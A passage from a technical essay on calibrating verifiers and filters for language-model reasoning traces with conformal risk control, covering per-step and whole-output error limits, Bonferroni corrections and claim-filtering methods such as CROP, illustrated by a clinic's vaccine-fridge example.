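Conventional significance levels can also imply a surprising weighting of errors. Viviano and colleagues cite Aleksey Tetenov's result that someone minimising worst-case regret would test at the 5% level only if they weighted regret over false positives 102 times as heavily as regret over misses. The clinic's 5% is a different quantity, the chance that accepted advice is wrong, and it came from a loss ratio of 20 to 1.

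One objection to using expected loss is that it requires numerical values for the harms and accurate probabilities, which an overseer may not have. If a verifier reports a 1% risk when the true risk is 10%, the clinic will leave its vaccines in place and lose 2 units on average instead of 1, and the calculation will not reveal the mistake. A calibrated limit needs neither, as long as new cases resemble the calibration cases. *CRC-Router* (2026) uses such a limit for medical AI agents. The user states the tolerable risk of wrong acceptance, and calibration sets a threshold for each type of finding that determines whether the system accepts or escalates it.

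A limit can also include prices where they exist, since conformal risk control can cap the average of any bounded loss that never falls as the threshold loosens. *NL2RCtrl* (2026) states that the most cautious setting must also meet the limit in every case. The clinic's spoiled stock satisfies both conditions, since flagging everything spoils nothing, but the clinic's total cost doesn't, because flagging everything means paying 1 for every move. So the method can cap the spoilage, but it can't find the cheapest balance between spoilage and needless moves.

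It is also sometimes impossible to meet a limit. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) tested a question-answering task on which models were wrong about 80% of the time and found no setting that could be certified, even for a limit of 20%. In such a case, the expected-loss calculation still gives an answer, which is to move the vaccines.

A clinic that knows its costs and has tested its verifier's probabilities against real outcomes should use both to decide each case. A company that supplies the check to thousands of clinics can't do this, because it doesn't know whether a given fridge holds 20 units of stock or 200. It can offer a limit on wrong acceptances and report the share of recommendations the check accepts. Each clinic can then compare the resulting error rate with its own threshold of 5% or 0.5%. Costs can also help to set the limit. In *Conformal Risk Control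 for AI-Assisted Mathematical Derivations*, Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and Patel derive an optimal risk level from decision theory and use calibration on past steps to enforce it.

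## Setting a limit for each step

A limit on each step is the simplest to calibrate, because every annotated trace supplies several steps. An overseer might promise, for example, that at most 5% of wrong steps get past the check. But the clinic acts on a recommendation at the end of a chain of steps. How much a 5% limit helps the clinic depends on what the 5% is a share of, and on what happens to the trace when the check flags one of its steps.

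### Calibrating on single steps

Suppose experts have found 199 wrong steps in past traces and the verifier has scored each for risk. The overseer picks the loosest threshold at which at most 9 of the 199 would pass. By the same argument as for whole traces, the next wrong step then has at most a $(9+1)/(199+1) = 5\%$ chance of passing, provided it is exchangeable with the 199. This calculation doesn't use sound steps, though they determine how useful the threshold is.

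Someone can easily calibrate a different quantity by accident if they put all the annotated steps into the same formula, including the sound ones, and count a failure for each step that is both wrong and accepted. That limits the share of all steps that are wrong and accepted, which is a much weaker guarantee than limiting the share of wrong steps that are accepted. *Task-Specified Active Metrological Inspection with Measurement-Steered VLA Manipulation and Deterministic Evidence Gating* (2026), which is about robots that check parts against a specification, calls the first the joint false-accept probability and the second the conditional false-accept probability. The conditional probability is the joint one divided by the share of cases that are bad.

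If every trace in a batch has 20 steps and exactly one of them is wrong, 5% of all steps are wrong. A check that accepts every step then meets a joint limit of 5%, even though it lets an error through in every trace.

### Twenty steps with a 5% error rate

If 5% of the *accepted* steps are wrong and errors occur independently, a 20-step chain has a $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, chance of being error-free and a 64% chance of containing at least one error. For an eight-step chain, the chance of at least one error is 34%. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves the general formula for the chance of no errors, $(1-\varepsilon)^N$ for $N$ steps with error rate $\varepsilon$, and gives $e^{-\varepsilon N}$ as an upper bound. To reduce the 20-step chain's chance of any error to 5%, each step's error rate would have to be about 0.26%.

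If we don't assume that errors at different steps are independent, a 5% error rate per step could mean that anywhere from 5% to 100% of traces contain an error. It is 5% if every step in a faulty trace is wrong, and 100% if each trace has exactly one wrong step, as in the batch above.

Steps in real chains can be far from independent. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as agents on jobs that require a series of calls to web services. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of the subtasks when it did them separately. If the steps were independent, it would have completed about 35% of the 20-subtask chains, but it completed 72.7%. For all 19 models together, excluding two families of chains with many tasks that no model passed, the predicted rate was 41.4% and the actual rate was 74.4%.

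Wan and colleagues suggest two reasons. One is that a model that handles the early parts of a job tends to handle the later parts too. The other is that the grading covers only the last subtask and the earlier ones it critically depends on. An agent can therefore get a side task wrong and still pass, just as the daily consumption figure in the fridge trace could be wrong without harming the vaccines. The formula overstated the failures here, but part of the gap comes from counting fewer errors as failures.

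Errors also cluster within a trace. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) measured how often models lose track of a changing state as they reason, and found an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. The higher rate applies only once a trace contains an error, so it adds errors to those traces but doesn't change how many traces have errors. Even when steps depend on one another, the chance that all of them are right is the product of each step's chance of being right given that all the earlier ones were. If the error rate after correct steps stayed at 3.1%, 53% of 20-step traces would have no errors.

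### When every step has to pass

Things look different if the 5% is the chance that a wrong step passes, and the overseer accepts a trace only when every step in it passes. Take any flawed trace and let $j$ be one of its wrong steps. The whole trace can pass only if step $j$ passes, so

$$\Pr(\text{every step passes}) \le \Pr(\text{step } j \text{ passes}) \le 0.05.$$

The proof doesn't depend on the number of steps or assume that the verifier's decisions on different steps are independent. A flawed 20-step trace therefore has at most a 5% chance of passing, the same limit as for a single wrong step. If the fridge draws 1.2 kW, claim 3 is wrong, and the trace passes only if the verifier accepts claim 3, whether or not it accepts the other seven.

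Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. The null hypothesis is a union ("claim 1 is wrong, or claim 2 is wrong, or ..."), and the test rejects it only in the intersection, where every separate test rejects its own part. Roger Berger published the result in 1982. *More Powerful Tests for the Sign Testing Problem* (Saikali and Berger, 1998) restates it for a product that has to meet several standards before a buyer should accept it. The lecture notes *Most Powerful Tests, Size of Union-Intersection and Intersection-Union Tests, p-Values* (2020) point out the practical advantage that one needs to know how each test behaves by itself, but not how the tests are correlated.

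In *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn's "Blood Simple" with a response by Senn* (2014), Berger applies the result to generic drugs, which must be neither much stronger nor much weaker than the original. Two tests at 5%, one for each requirement, give an overall test at 5%. The philosopher Deborah Mayo, who hosted the exchange on her blog, observed that a drug can't be both too strong and too weak. She asked whether the bound would still hold if a candidate could fail on both counts, like a job applicant who is weak in both philosophy and statistics, and concluded that it would. If a chain of reasoning has two wrong steps, both must escape detection for the chain to be accepted.

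Drug regulators rely on the same logic. For some conditions, a drug must work on two separate outcomes. For migraine, these can be pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) requires no correction in such cases because the trial succeeds only if it shows an effect on both outcomes. But the agency warns that this requirement makes a trial more likely to miss a real effect. If a trial has an 80% chance of showing a real effect on each outcome, and the two are independent, it has only a 64% chance of showing both. Some people have proposed compensating by testing each outcome at a significance level of 6% or 7%, but the FDA doesn't allow this.

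Each added step gives the verifier another chance to reject a sound trace. If it passes 90% of sound steps, independently, then 43% of sound 8-step traces pass, but only 12% of sound 20-step traces do. For 60% of sound 20-step traces to pass, the verifier would have to pass about 97.5% of sound steps while still stopping 95% of wrong ones.

Saikali and Berger show that one can sometimes accept more traces without raising the 5% error rate. Their method is mathematically correct, but it would be hard to defend in an oversight setting such as the clinic's. For two independent tests, it also accepts when both p-values fall in the same higher band, for example when both are between 0.05 and 0.10. A two-step trace with p-values of 0.07 and 0.08 would pass, while one with 0.01 and 0.07 would not.

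Checking larger units is a more practical way to reject fewer sound traces. *Graph of Verification*, by Fang, Zhang and colleagues, arranges a trace as a dependency graph whose units can be single statements or whole paragraphs. A language model checks each unit in order, using earlier units that have already passed. The trace is valid only if every unit passes, and checking normally stops at the first failure. Fewer units give a sound trace fewer chances to fail, but a verifier may overlook a small slip in a long paragraph, so changing the unit size requires calibrating again.

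### Which wrong steps to calibrate on

The proof requires that *each* wrong step have at most a 5% chance of passing, but calibration on a pool of wrong steps only controls the average. Suppose that among 100 flawed traces, 50 have one subtle error each, which passes 20% of the time, and the other 50 have nine obvious errors each, which pass 1% of the time. Because 450 of the 500 wrong steps are obvious errors, an average of only 14.5 steps pass, or 2.9%, which is below the 5% limit. But a fifth of the traces with a subtle error can get through the gate, which is 10% of all the flawed traces.

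The remedy is to use one wrong step from each flawed trace, and the first is the natural choice. A flawed trace can pass only if its first wrong step passes. If at most 5% of first wrong steps pass, then at most 5% of flawed traces do, on average over the kinds of flawed traces that the calibration set represents. Using the first wrong step also removes the need to decide whether to count inherited errors. In a trace written in order, everything the first wrong step relies on comes earlier and is right, so the first error is always a local one. In the fridge trace, it is claim 3 whether or not inherited errors count.

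The drawback is that each flawed trace now supplies only one calibration case, and much of the convenience of working with steps is lost. It may be simpler to calibrate the whole output directly, as filtering methods do.

### When the surviving steps are kept

The gate throws out the whole trace if one step fails. Many checks instead remove only the flagged steps. Each wrong step could then go undetected, so the chance that the output contains at least one can exceed 5%. The fridge trace has five false claims, counting the wrong power draw and the inherited errors. If each had an independent 5% chance of surviving, at least one would survive 23% of the time.

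The FDA makes the same distinction for trials. When success on any one of several outcomes is enough for approval, an ineffective drug has several chances to pass by luck. With ten independent outcomes and a 2.5% chance of a false success on each, the chance of at least one false success is about 22%.

The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the limit by the number of tests. It rests on the fact that the chance of at least one event is never more than the sum of the separate chances. If each of $m$ steps, when wrong, passes with probability at most $\alpha/m$, then

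$$\Pr(\text{some wrong step passes}) \le m \times \frac{\alpha}{m} = \alpha,$$

under any dependence between steps. The price rises with the length of the trace:

| | Limit per wrong step | Fewest wrong steps needed for calibration | Sound steps that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5% | 19 | 90% |
| 8 steps | 0.625% | 159 | 67% |
| 20 steps | 0.25% | 399 | 55% |

The third column gives the smallest $n$ for which $1/(n+1)$ is within the limit. If one step in ten is wrong, finding 399 wrong steps requires annotating about 4,000 steps. The last column is an illustration that assumes the verifier's scores for wrong and sound steps follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced so that a 5% limit lets 90% of sound steps through.

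The limit per step is this strict largely because it guards against the worst case. The correction divides by all 20 steps because nobody knows which ones are wrong, but if only two are, the chance that either of them passes is at most 0.5%. Assuming independence would raise the limit per step only from 0.25% to 0.256%. The limit could rise further if wrong steps tend to pass or fail together, but someone would have to measure how strong that tendency is.

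The shares don't have to be equal. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) splits a risk budget among the stages of a system, certifies each stage against its own share, and adds up the shares to get a limit for the whole system. Its proof requires fixing the budgets and thresholds before looking at the certification data. An overseer could likewise give a larger share to steps that are hard to verify, such as the fridge's power draw, and a smaller one to simple arithmetic.

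A gate needs the same kind of correction if the aim is to limit false alarms, because a sound trace gets stopped if any one of its steps is flagged. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) addresses a similar problem. Its null hypothesis is that the model is unlikely to hallucinate (give a confident but false answer) on a given prompt. The method computes several warning scores for the prompt and raises an alarm if any of them is extreme enough, using tighter thresholds to control false alarms. With four scores and a 5% limit, a single p-value below about 0.6% is enough to raise an alarm, and so are four p-values all below 2.4%.

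With the Bonferroni correction, a 5% limit on false alarms for a 20-step gate means flagging at most 0.25% of sound steps. With the bell curves from the table, a threshold that lenient lets 45% of wrong steps through. One threshold can't satisfy both limits, so the overseer needs a better verifier or must decide which error matters more.

### How many accepted traces are wrong

As with single claims, how far the clinic can trust a trace that passed depends on how many were flawed to begin with. Suppose flawed traces pass the gate 5% of the time and sound ones 60% of the time. If 200 of 1,000 traces are flawed, 10 flawed and 480 sound ones pass, so 2% of the accepted traces are wrong. If 800 are flawed, 40 flawed and 120 sound ones pass, and 25% of the accepted traces are wrong. In general, if a share $\pi$ of traces is flawed, the share of accepted traces that are wrong is

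$$\frac{0.05\,\pi}{0.05\,\pi + 0.60\,(1-\pi)}.$$

Setting the formula equal to the clinic's threshold of 5% gives $\pi \approx 0.39$. So if every flawed trace ends in bad advice, the clinic can rely on this gate as long as no more than about 39% of traces are flawed.

The 5% in this calculation is an upper limit, and the true figure may be much lower because the verifier must also pass the flawed trace's sound steps. If it passes each sound step with 90% probability, independently of the others, a 20-step trace with one wrong step passes only $0.05 \times 0.9^{19}$, or 0.7%, of the time. Sound traces pass 12% of the time, so if 20% of traces are flawed, 1.4% of the accepted ones would be wrong. An overseer can replace the assumed pass rates for flawed and sound traces with rates measured on past traces, but the share of flawed traces has to be measured in the setting where people will use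 the check.

### CRC-Derive

CRC-Derive, a workflow by Karuturi and colleagues, applies step limits to mathematical derivations. A language model proposes steps, and a threshold calibrated on annotated steps determines which ones the researcher receives as accepted. The workflow limits the false acceptance rate, which Karuturi and colleagues describe as the "expected fraction of incorrect steps passed to the researcher". The name suggests the share of wrong steps that pass, but the description could also mean the share of passed steps that are wrong.

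The Bonferroni correction they use for whole derivations is valid on either reading. If at most $\alpha/m$ of the wrong steps pass, the sum above applies. If instead the share of a derivation's accepted steps that are wrong averages at most $\alpha/m$, then at most a fraction $\alpha$ of derivations can contain an accepted error, because each one that does has a wrong share of at least $1/m$. The uncorrected gate argument works only on the first reading. It also wouldn't work for a researcher who repairs the flagged steps and keeps the accepted ones, because each wrong step in the derivation is then another chance for an error to remain.

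Karuturi and colleagues state that 185 annotated steps are enough for calibration. That happens to be the number needed to estimate a rate to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence by Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average strays from its true value:

$$\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \times 0.1^2} \approx 184.4.$$

This may be where the figure comes from. If so, the margin is wide compared with a 5% target. Under the conformal formula, the lowest limit that 185 cases can support is $1/186$, or 0.54%. With the Bonferroni correction, that allows a 5% limit on a derivation of up to nine steps, but not on one of 20 steps. If only the wrong steps count as cases, and one step in ten is wrong, 185 annotations yield 18 or 19 cases, barely enough for a 5% limit on a single step.

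They also ran a study with 10 machine-learning researchers and 100 derivation tasks. Compared with unassisted manual review, CRC-Derive cut the time to a correct proof by 41% and the number of propagated errors by 77%. These large effects make it plausible that researchers do better with a check like this than by reading every step alone. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the calibrated threshold rather than the rest of the tool. Researchers might have done just as well with the verifier's raw scores and a threshold picked by eye. Testing that would require a third group using that setup.

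A paired test of the time saved gave a p-value of $4.8 \times 10^{-29}$. That is too small to have come from ten pairs, so the test must have compared individual tasks. The result is therefore strong evidence about these ten people on tasks like these, but weaker evidence about other researchers. A fall in propagated errors also doesn't show whether the guarantee held. To check that, someone would have to count how many wrong steps passed and compare the rate with the promised $\alpha$.

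## Setting a limit for the whole output

When a check removes flagged steps and keeps the rest, limiting the error rate for each step guarantees little about the remaining text. Calibrating on the remaining text is more direct. An overseer can then promise that, say, at most 10% of filtered outputs contain a false claim, however many claims they hold. The share of filtered outputs that contain a false claim is the per-output error rate, and most conformal methods for filtering a model's claims are designed to limit it. They differ mainly in what they remove, and therefore in how much text remains.

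### Filtering claim by claim

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) started this line of work with *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*. They proposed that a model can make an answer less likely to be wrong by making it less specific. If a fridge draws 1.2 kW, an answer that gives its power draw as 0.8 kW is wrong, but an answer that leaves the figure out isn't. If the model keeps removing details, it eventually reaches an empty answer, which can't be wrong.

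In their system, GPT-4 answers a question and splits its answer into claims. The system removes claims whose risk score is above a threshold, and GPT-4 merges the rest into a text. The risk score that worked best came from asking GPT-4 the same question five more times and counting how many of the new answers contained the claim. For calibration, people check every claim in a set of past answers. An answer's breaking point is the lowest risk score among its false claims, and the filtered answer is free of errors as long as the threshold is below that score. The threshold follows the same rule as in the clinic's calibration. With 99 past answers and a 10% limit, it goes just below the tenth-lowest breaking point.

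Mohri and Hashimoto tried this on 50 prompts from each of three sets: biographies, questions people had typed into Google, and competition problems from the MATH dataset. They repeatedly used half of each set for calibration and the other half for testing. On average, the share of error-free answers closely matched the target. Only about a quarter of GPT-4's unfiltered biographies were free of errors. Filtering raised this to about 80% but removed roughly half the claims. On MATH, filtering raised the share by about 15 percentage points and removed only about 10% of the claims. With just 25 calibration prompts, the share of error-free answers a user got depended heavily on which prompts were drawn, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

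### Tolerating some errors, or a higher risk

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) showed in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* that the calibration works for any measure of damage that is zero for an empty output and never falls when the filter lets in more claims. The number of false claims meets both conditions, so one can limit the chance that an output contains more than, say, three of them. That chance is the relaxed familywise rate that Lehmann and Romano proposed in 2005, applied to a model's answer. The share of false claims doesn't meet the second condition, because letting in true claims lowers it.

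Cherian and colleagues used this version for biographies by GPT-3.5, where their risk scores were too weak to set a useful limit on any error at all. They suggest it for tasks where errors do little harm or are hard to avoid, such as holiday tips. It wouldn't suit the clinic, because if experts count only local errors, the fridge trace has one false claim. A filter that allows three could let the whole trace through, including the advice to leave the vaccines in place.

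They also let the guaranteed level vary with the prompt. When they asked GPT-3.5 how often people need a shingles vaccine, a filter with a guaranteed 90% chance of no errors removed nearly the whole answer. Their adaptive version kept nearly all of it but guaranteed only a 63% chance. They used one part of the data to estimate, for each kind of prompt, how low the guaranteed level must be to keep at least 70% of the claims. They used the rest to make the levels accurate on average, so that among answers with a guaranteed level between 70% and 80%, between 70% and 80% are free of errors.

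Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, object that high-stakes uses need a fixed limit. When they ran the adaptive version on biographies, only 72% of the filtered outputs were free of errors. A clinic that ignored any answer with a guarantee below 95% would have had to ignore every answer to Cherian and colleagues' medical questions, where the guarantees ranged from about 50% to 85%.

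A better risk score lets a filter keep more claims at the same limit. Cherian and colleagues combined four scores, using weights trained to keep as many claims as possible. At a 10% limit, the share of claims kept on the medical questions rose from 24% to 39%.

Noh and colleagues changed how the filter uses the scores. Every added claim raises the chance of an error somewhere in the output. Their filter therefore ranks the claims by how likely three language models estimate them to be true, and adds claims until the next one would bring the product of the probabilities below a threshold. Calibration sets the threshold, so the limit holds even if the estimates are inaccurate or the claims depend on each other.

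At a 10% limit on medical questions, this filter kept 50% of the claims. Cherian and colleagues' filter, with its level fixed, kept 31%, and Mohri and Hashimoto's kept 2%. At a 5% limit, the figures fell to 30%, 18% and 1%. The 2% is hard to reconcile with the 24% that Cherian and colleagues got using Mohri and Hashimoto's score on questions from the same collection. Retention evidently depends heavily on details of the setup, so one shouldn't expect any of these percentages to hold in a new application.

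### Keeping claims together with their premises

Filtering claims one at a time works badly when they depend on each other. Suppose the verifier gives the eight fridge claims, in order, risks of 0.02, 0.05, 0.30, 0.01, 0.04, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.03. At a threshold of 0.10, the filter removes only claim 3, the power draw, and the nurse still reads that the vaccines should stay where they are. The threshold would have to be below 0.02 to also remove the four claims that inherit the error. That would leave only claim 4, that 10.8 kWh is usable, without the two figures it depends on.

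Rubin-Toles and colleagues show the same thing on a MATH problem about points on a line. The filter removed a step that calculated a slope but kept the next step, which sets "these" slopes equal. Every remaining claim was true, but a reader could no longer follow the argument.

They therefore propose a stricter standard. An ordered list of claims $(y_1, \dots, y_n)$ is coherently factual if every claim $y_i$ is deducible from the earlier claims $(y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$, the question, and a body of accepted facts. They leave "deducible" undefined because a step that is obvious to a mathematician may not be obvious to a schoolchild. Instead, they rely on human annotators to judge whether a claim is deducible. A true claim can fail this standard for lack of support. The standard does not require relevance, so a list of sound but irrelevant claims would pass.

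Filtering to this standard requires a dependency graph. An ideal graph would connect every sound claim to the accepted facts, and one could simply keep the connected claims and discard the rest. Nobody has such a graph, so Rubin-Toles and colleagues use what they call an approximate deducibility graph, which a language model draws. The graph has to meet two conditions, both about sets of claims that include all their own ancestors:

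- If some ordering of such a set is coherently factual, every ordering that follows the arrows must be too.
- If no ordering of the set is coherently factual, adding more claims must not repair it.

Unnecessary arrows are compatible with both conditions, although they can reduce retention somewhat. Missing arrows are more dangerous because the filter may keep a claim without something it depends on.

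The algorithm tries each risk score in the trace as a threshold. It selects the claims at or below the threshold, goes through them in the order of the arrows, and drops any claim with an ancestor missing from the selection. For the fridge trace at 0.10, it selects everything except claim 3. It then drops claims 5 and 8, which rest on claim 3, and then claims 6 and 7. This leaves claims 1, 2 and 4: the battery stores 12 kWh and 90% of that is usable, so 10.8 kWh is usable.

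As the threshold rises, each of these sets contains the one before it. The trace's breaking point is the threshold at which a set first fails to be coherently factual, and calibration then proceeds as for the simpler filter. For the fridge trace, the breaking point is 0.30, where claim 3 is first included, compared with 0.02 without the graph. Removing claim 3 also removes the errors that other claims inherit from it, so the threshold no longer has to be low enough to exclude each of those errors separately.

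With $n$ calibration outputs and a limit of $\alpha$, the theorem is

$$1 - \alpha \;\le\; \Pr(\text{filtered output is coherently factual}) \;\le\; 1 - \alpha + \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

The lower bound requires only exchangeability. If the graphs are poor, more calibration outputs fail and the threshold becomes stricter. The upper bound, which ensures that the filter isn't much stricter than necessary, also requires graphs that meet the two conditions and at least one error in every output.

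The lower bound assumes, however, that the labels for the filtered outputs are correct. Having people judge every possible filtered version of an output is laborious, so Rubin-Toles and colleagues calibrated on simpler labels, for which annotators judged each claim as if its ancestors in the graph were true. Any mistakes in the graph carry over into these labels. On MATH, they compared the results with direct human judgements of the filtered outputs, and both bounds held. On FELM, a more varied set of reasoning problems, they had only the simpler labels and found some miscalibration, which may be due to faulty graphs.

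On MATH, the method kept close to 80% of the claims when 90% of outputs were coherently factual, and nearly 90% of the claims when 85% were. At the 10% limit, 64% of the error-free outputs contained the correct final answer, the same as with claim-by-claim filtering. The other 36% gave a sound argument but ended before reaching an answer.

A model can try to finish such an argument. Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave the filtered claims back to GPT along with the original question and asked it to fill in the gaps. They counted the new output as wrong if any of its new claims or reasoning was wrong:

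| Limit used in filtering | Errors after coherent filtering | Errors after claim-by-claim filtering |
|---|---|---|
| No filtered claims supplied | 28% | 28% |
| 5% | 10% | 26% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 16.6% |
| 15% | 14% | 18.8% |

Coherent fragments helped more than claim-by-claim filtering at every limit. The difference was largest at 5%, where claim-by-claim filtering hardly helped, perhaps because such a strict filter leaves fragments that are hard to build on. The guarantee covers only the claims the filter keeps, not the text a model adds to them, so 10% of the completed outputs in the table contained an error even with a 5% limit.

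How well this works elsewhere depends on which model draws the graphs. Rubin-Toles and colleagues compared ten graphs by GPT-4o with ideal graphs they had drawn by hand. All ten met the two conditions, and they were on average 1.8 edits from the ideal. Of ten graphs by Llama 3.1 70B, only four met the conditions, and the average distance was 10.7 edits. GPT-4o also did poorly on longer outputs. Its graphs for biographies were nonsensical and contained cycles, since most facts about a person's life don't follow from one another.

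On ten problems, however, GPT-4o's graphs were more useful for filtering than the ideal ones. GPT-4o also tends to draw arrows between wrong claims, which an ideal graph doesn't need. These arrows keep a wrong claim out of the output until the wrong claim it came from is included.

### Training the risk score

Coherent filtering can remove many true claims when the limit is strict. Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026), in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, found that it removed up to 60% of them at limits below 10%. They used 202 MATH problems with solutions by GPT-5-mini, averaging 7.3 claims each, and 710 FELM problems averaging 4 claims.

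Much of the loss comes from scoring claims by how often they reappear when the model answers again, because claims from a correct but unusual solution rarely do. One solution in the data had 12 claims, all correct, but the model seldom used the same method again, and the filter removed all 12 at a 6% limit.

Hittesdorf and colleagues wanted to train a score that keeps as many true claims as possible. The usual training method, gradient descent, improves a score through many tiny adjustments, based on how each one changes the result. This doesn't work with a hard threshold, because a tiny change in a claim's score usually has no effect and occasionally flips the claim from removed to kept. In training, they therefore replace every yes-or-no decision with a gradual one. A claim near the threshold counts as partly kept, and it counts for less if its ancestors are only partly kept. They prove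 that this soft version approaches the original algorithm as the transitions get sharper. After training, they use the learned score in the original algorithm, so the guarantee still applies.

At a 3% limit on MATH, the average number of claims kept rose 141%, from 0.73 to 1.76 per problem, which is still only about a quarter of the 7.3 claims in a typical solution. At limits from 5% to 8%, the learned score kept 60% to 105% more claims than the original one, and it kept nine of the 12 claims in the unusual solution. On FELM, the learned score did better at the low and high ends of the range from 1% to 10% and worse in the middle. At limits of 1% and 2% on MATH, the filter rejected every claim. Hittesdorf and colleagues attribute this to the small number of calibration problems with errors, since 81% of the solutions were entirely correct.

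An overseer should be wary of the score because two of its most influential features, a claim's position in the trace and how well the graph connects it to other claims, describe the structure of the reasoning and not its content. Hittesdorf and colleagues warn that the score may not generalize to reasoning that is well structured but wrong. The fridge trace is an example, because its structure is the same whether the fridge draws 0.8 or 1.2 kW.

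### Keeping the start of a trace

One can also keep premises and conclusions together without a graph. Rubin-Toles and colleagues observe that every initial stretch of a coherently factual list is itself coherently factual. So if a trace puts premises before the claims that rest on them, a single cut is enough, keeping everything before it. Mohri and Hashimoto mentioned this option in passing, and Cheung and colleagues turned it into a method called CROP.

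CROP keeps steps from the beginning of a finished trace until it reaches one whose risk is above the threshold. If $R_t$ is the risk score of step $t$ and $\lambda$ is the threshold, the number of steps it keeps is

$$M_\lambda = \max\{m : R_t \le \lambda \text{ for every } t \le m\}.$$

The loss is 1 if any of these $M_\lambda$ steps is wrong, and 0 otherwise. Raising the threshold can only add steps to the kept stretch, so it never lowers the loss. The calibration proof for whole traces therefore applies unchanged, and the chance that the kept stretch contains an error is at most $\alpha$, on average over calibration sets and new traces. Annotators only have to find the first error in each past trace.

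One of Cheung and colleagues' examples is a word problem about a boy with 90 trading cards who loses 8 and buys 14. The model calculated the new total as 90 + 14 = 104, leaving out the lost cards. The verifier gave this step a risk of 0.473, above the threshold of 0.156. But it gave every later step, including the wrong final answer, a risk below 0.05, presumably because the arithmetic after the error was correct. A claim-by-claim filter with that threshold would have kept the wrong answer. CROP kept the two sound steps before the error, and a second model solved the problem from there.

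The price of such a simple rule is that CROP also discards sound steps that happen to come after a flagged one. With the risk scores from above, the three filters would keep these claims of the fridge trace:

| Threshold | Claim by claim | With all ancestors | Initial stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2 |
| 0.04 | 1, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 4 | none | none |

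Claim 4, the usable charge, doesn't depend on the power draw, but CROP loses it at 0.10 because the model wrote it after claim 3. (In practice, each filter would have its own calibrated threshold for a given limit, so the rows show how the filters cut and not which one keeps more at equal risk.)

Cheung and colleagues compared CROP with whole-trace abstention, which accepts or rejects each trace as a unit. Both methods used the same verifier and the same 5% limit. On arithmetic problems, CROP kept 97.2% of the steps and abstention kept 95.8%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, CROP kept 81.6% and abstention kept 77.9%, with overlapping margins of error. CROP also stopped closer to the first error on both sets.

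On the two sets combined, however, CROP accepted fewer traces in full than abstention did. Abstention fails only if it accepts a whole trace that contains an error, while CROP fails whenever the part it keeps includes the first error. CROP therefore needs a threshold at least as strict as abstention's to meet the same limit. A clinic that needs the recommendation at the end of the trace may do better with abstention, while CROP is more useful to people who can use the early steps on their own.

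The verifier that scores best on standard tests also may not be the best one for CROP. Verifiers are commonly judged by AUROC, the chance that a verifier ranks a random wrong step as riskier than a random sound one. Cheung and colleagues found that a verifier with a higher AUROC sometimes led to shorter stretches. This can happen because a single false alarm on the first step makes CROP discard the whole trace, however well the verifier ranks the other steps.

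To test whether the early steps are useful, they asked four models to solve each problem again, given the question alone, the full original trace, the result of whole-trace abstention, or the stretch that CROP had kept. CROP was most accurate in five of the eight combinations of model and dataset, beating the best alternative by up to 5.5 points. In the other three, it did about a point worse. Two of those three involved Llama 3.1 8B. A Llama model had also written the original traces, and Llama was more likely to repeat the original wrong answer when it saw part of the trace.

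The benefit depended on whether the kept part of the trace contained an error. Among flawed traces whose original answer was wrong, accuracy with CROP was 5.7 points higher than with the question alone when CROP stopped before the last correct step preceding the first error, and 5.9 points higher when it stopped exactly at that step. When the kept part extended past the first error, accuracy was 20.1 points lower than with the question alone. This supports treating any error as a full failure when further reasoning will build on the kept claims.

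A 5% limit may also not be strict enough. The limit covers all traces, but only 402 of the 2,819 in these two sets, or 14%, contained an error, so it allows up to 35% of the flawed traces to keep an error. Supplying a clean stretch gains about 6 points and supplying a contaminated one loses 20, so for flawed traces it stops being worthwhile once more than about 22% of the stretches are contaminated. The problem gets worse as the model improves and fewer traces contain errors. Cheung and colleagues left out a set of logic problems because only 1.8% of its traces had errors. At a 5% limit, CROP kept every step of every trace, including the errors, and still met its guarantee.

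### Empty outputs

In the bottom row of the table above, two of the filters remove the entire fridge trace. An empty output contains no false claim, so it counts as a success. All the methods in this section rely on this convention. Without it, even the strictest threshold might not meet the limit.

A filter can therefore meet its limit partly by staying silent. Suppose the limit is 10% and half the outputs are empty. Out of 100 outputs, 10 may contain an error, and all 10 must be among the 50 that say something. So up to 20% of the outputs that anyone can use may contain an error. In general,

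$$\Pr(\text{error} \mid \text{not empty}) = \frac{\Pr(\text{error})}{\Pr(\text{not empty})} \le \frac{\alpha}{\Pr(\text{not empty})}.$$

Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, measured the effect on models that look things up before they answer. In their system, a model searches Wikipedia, decides whether to search again, and writes an answer, which a conformal filter then trims claim by claim. The results below are for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. The last column divides the limit by the share of answers that are not empty:

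| Limit | Answers not empty | Of these, with an unsupported claim | Highest share the limit allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 34.7% | |
| 20% | 79% | 21.9% | 25% |
| 15% | 63% | 17.8% | 24% |
| 10% | 51% | 15.5% | 19% |
| 7.5% | 36% | 13.9% | 21% |
| 5% | 17% | 10.9% | 29% |

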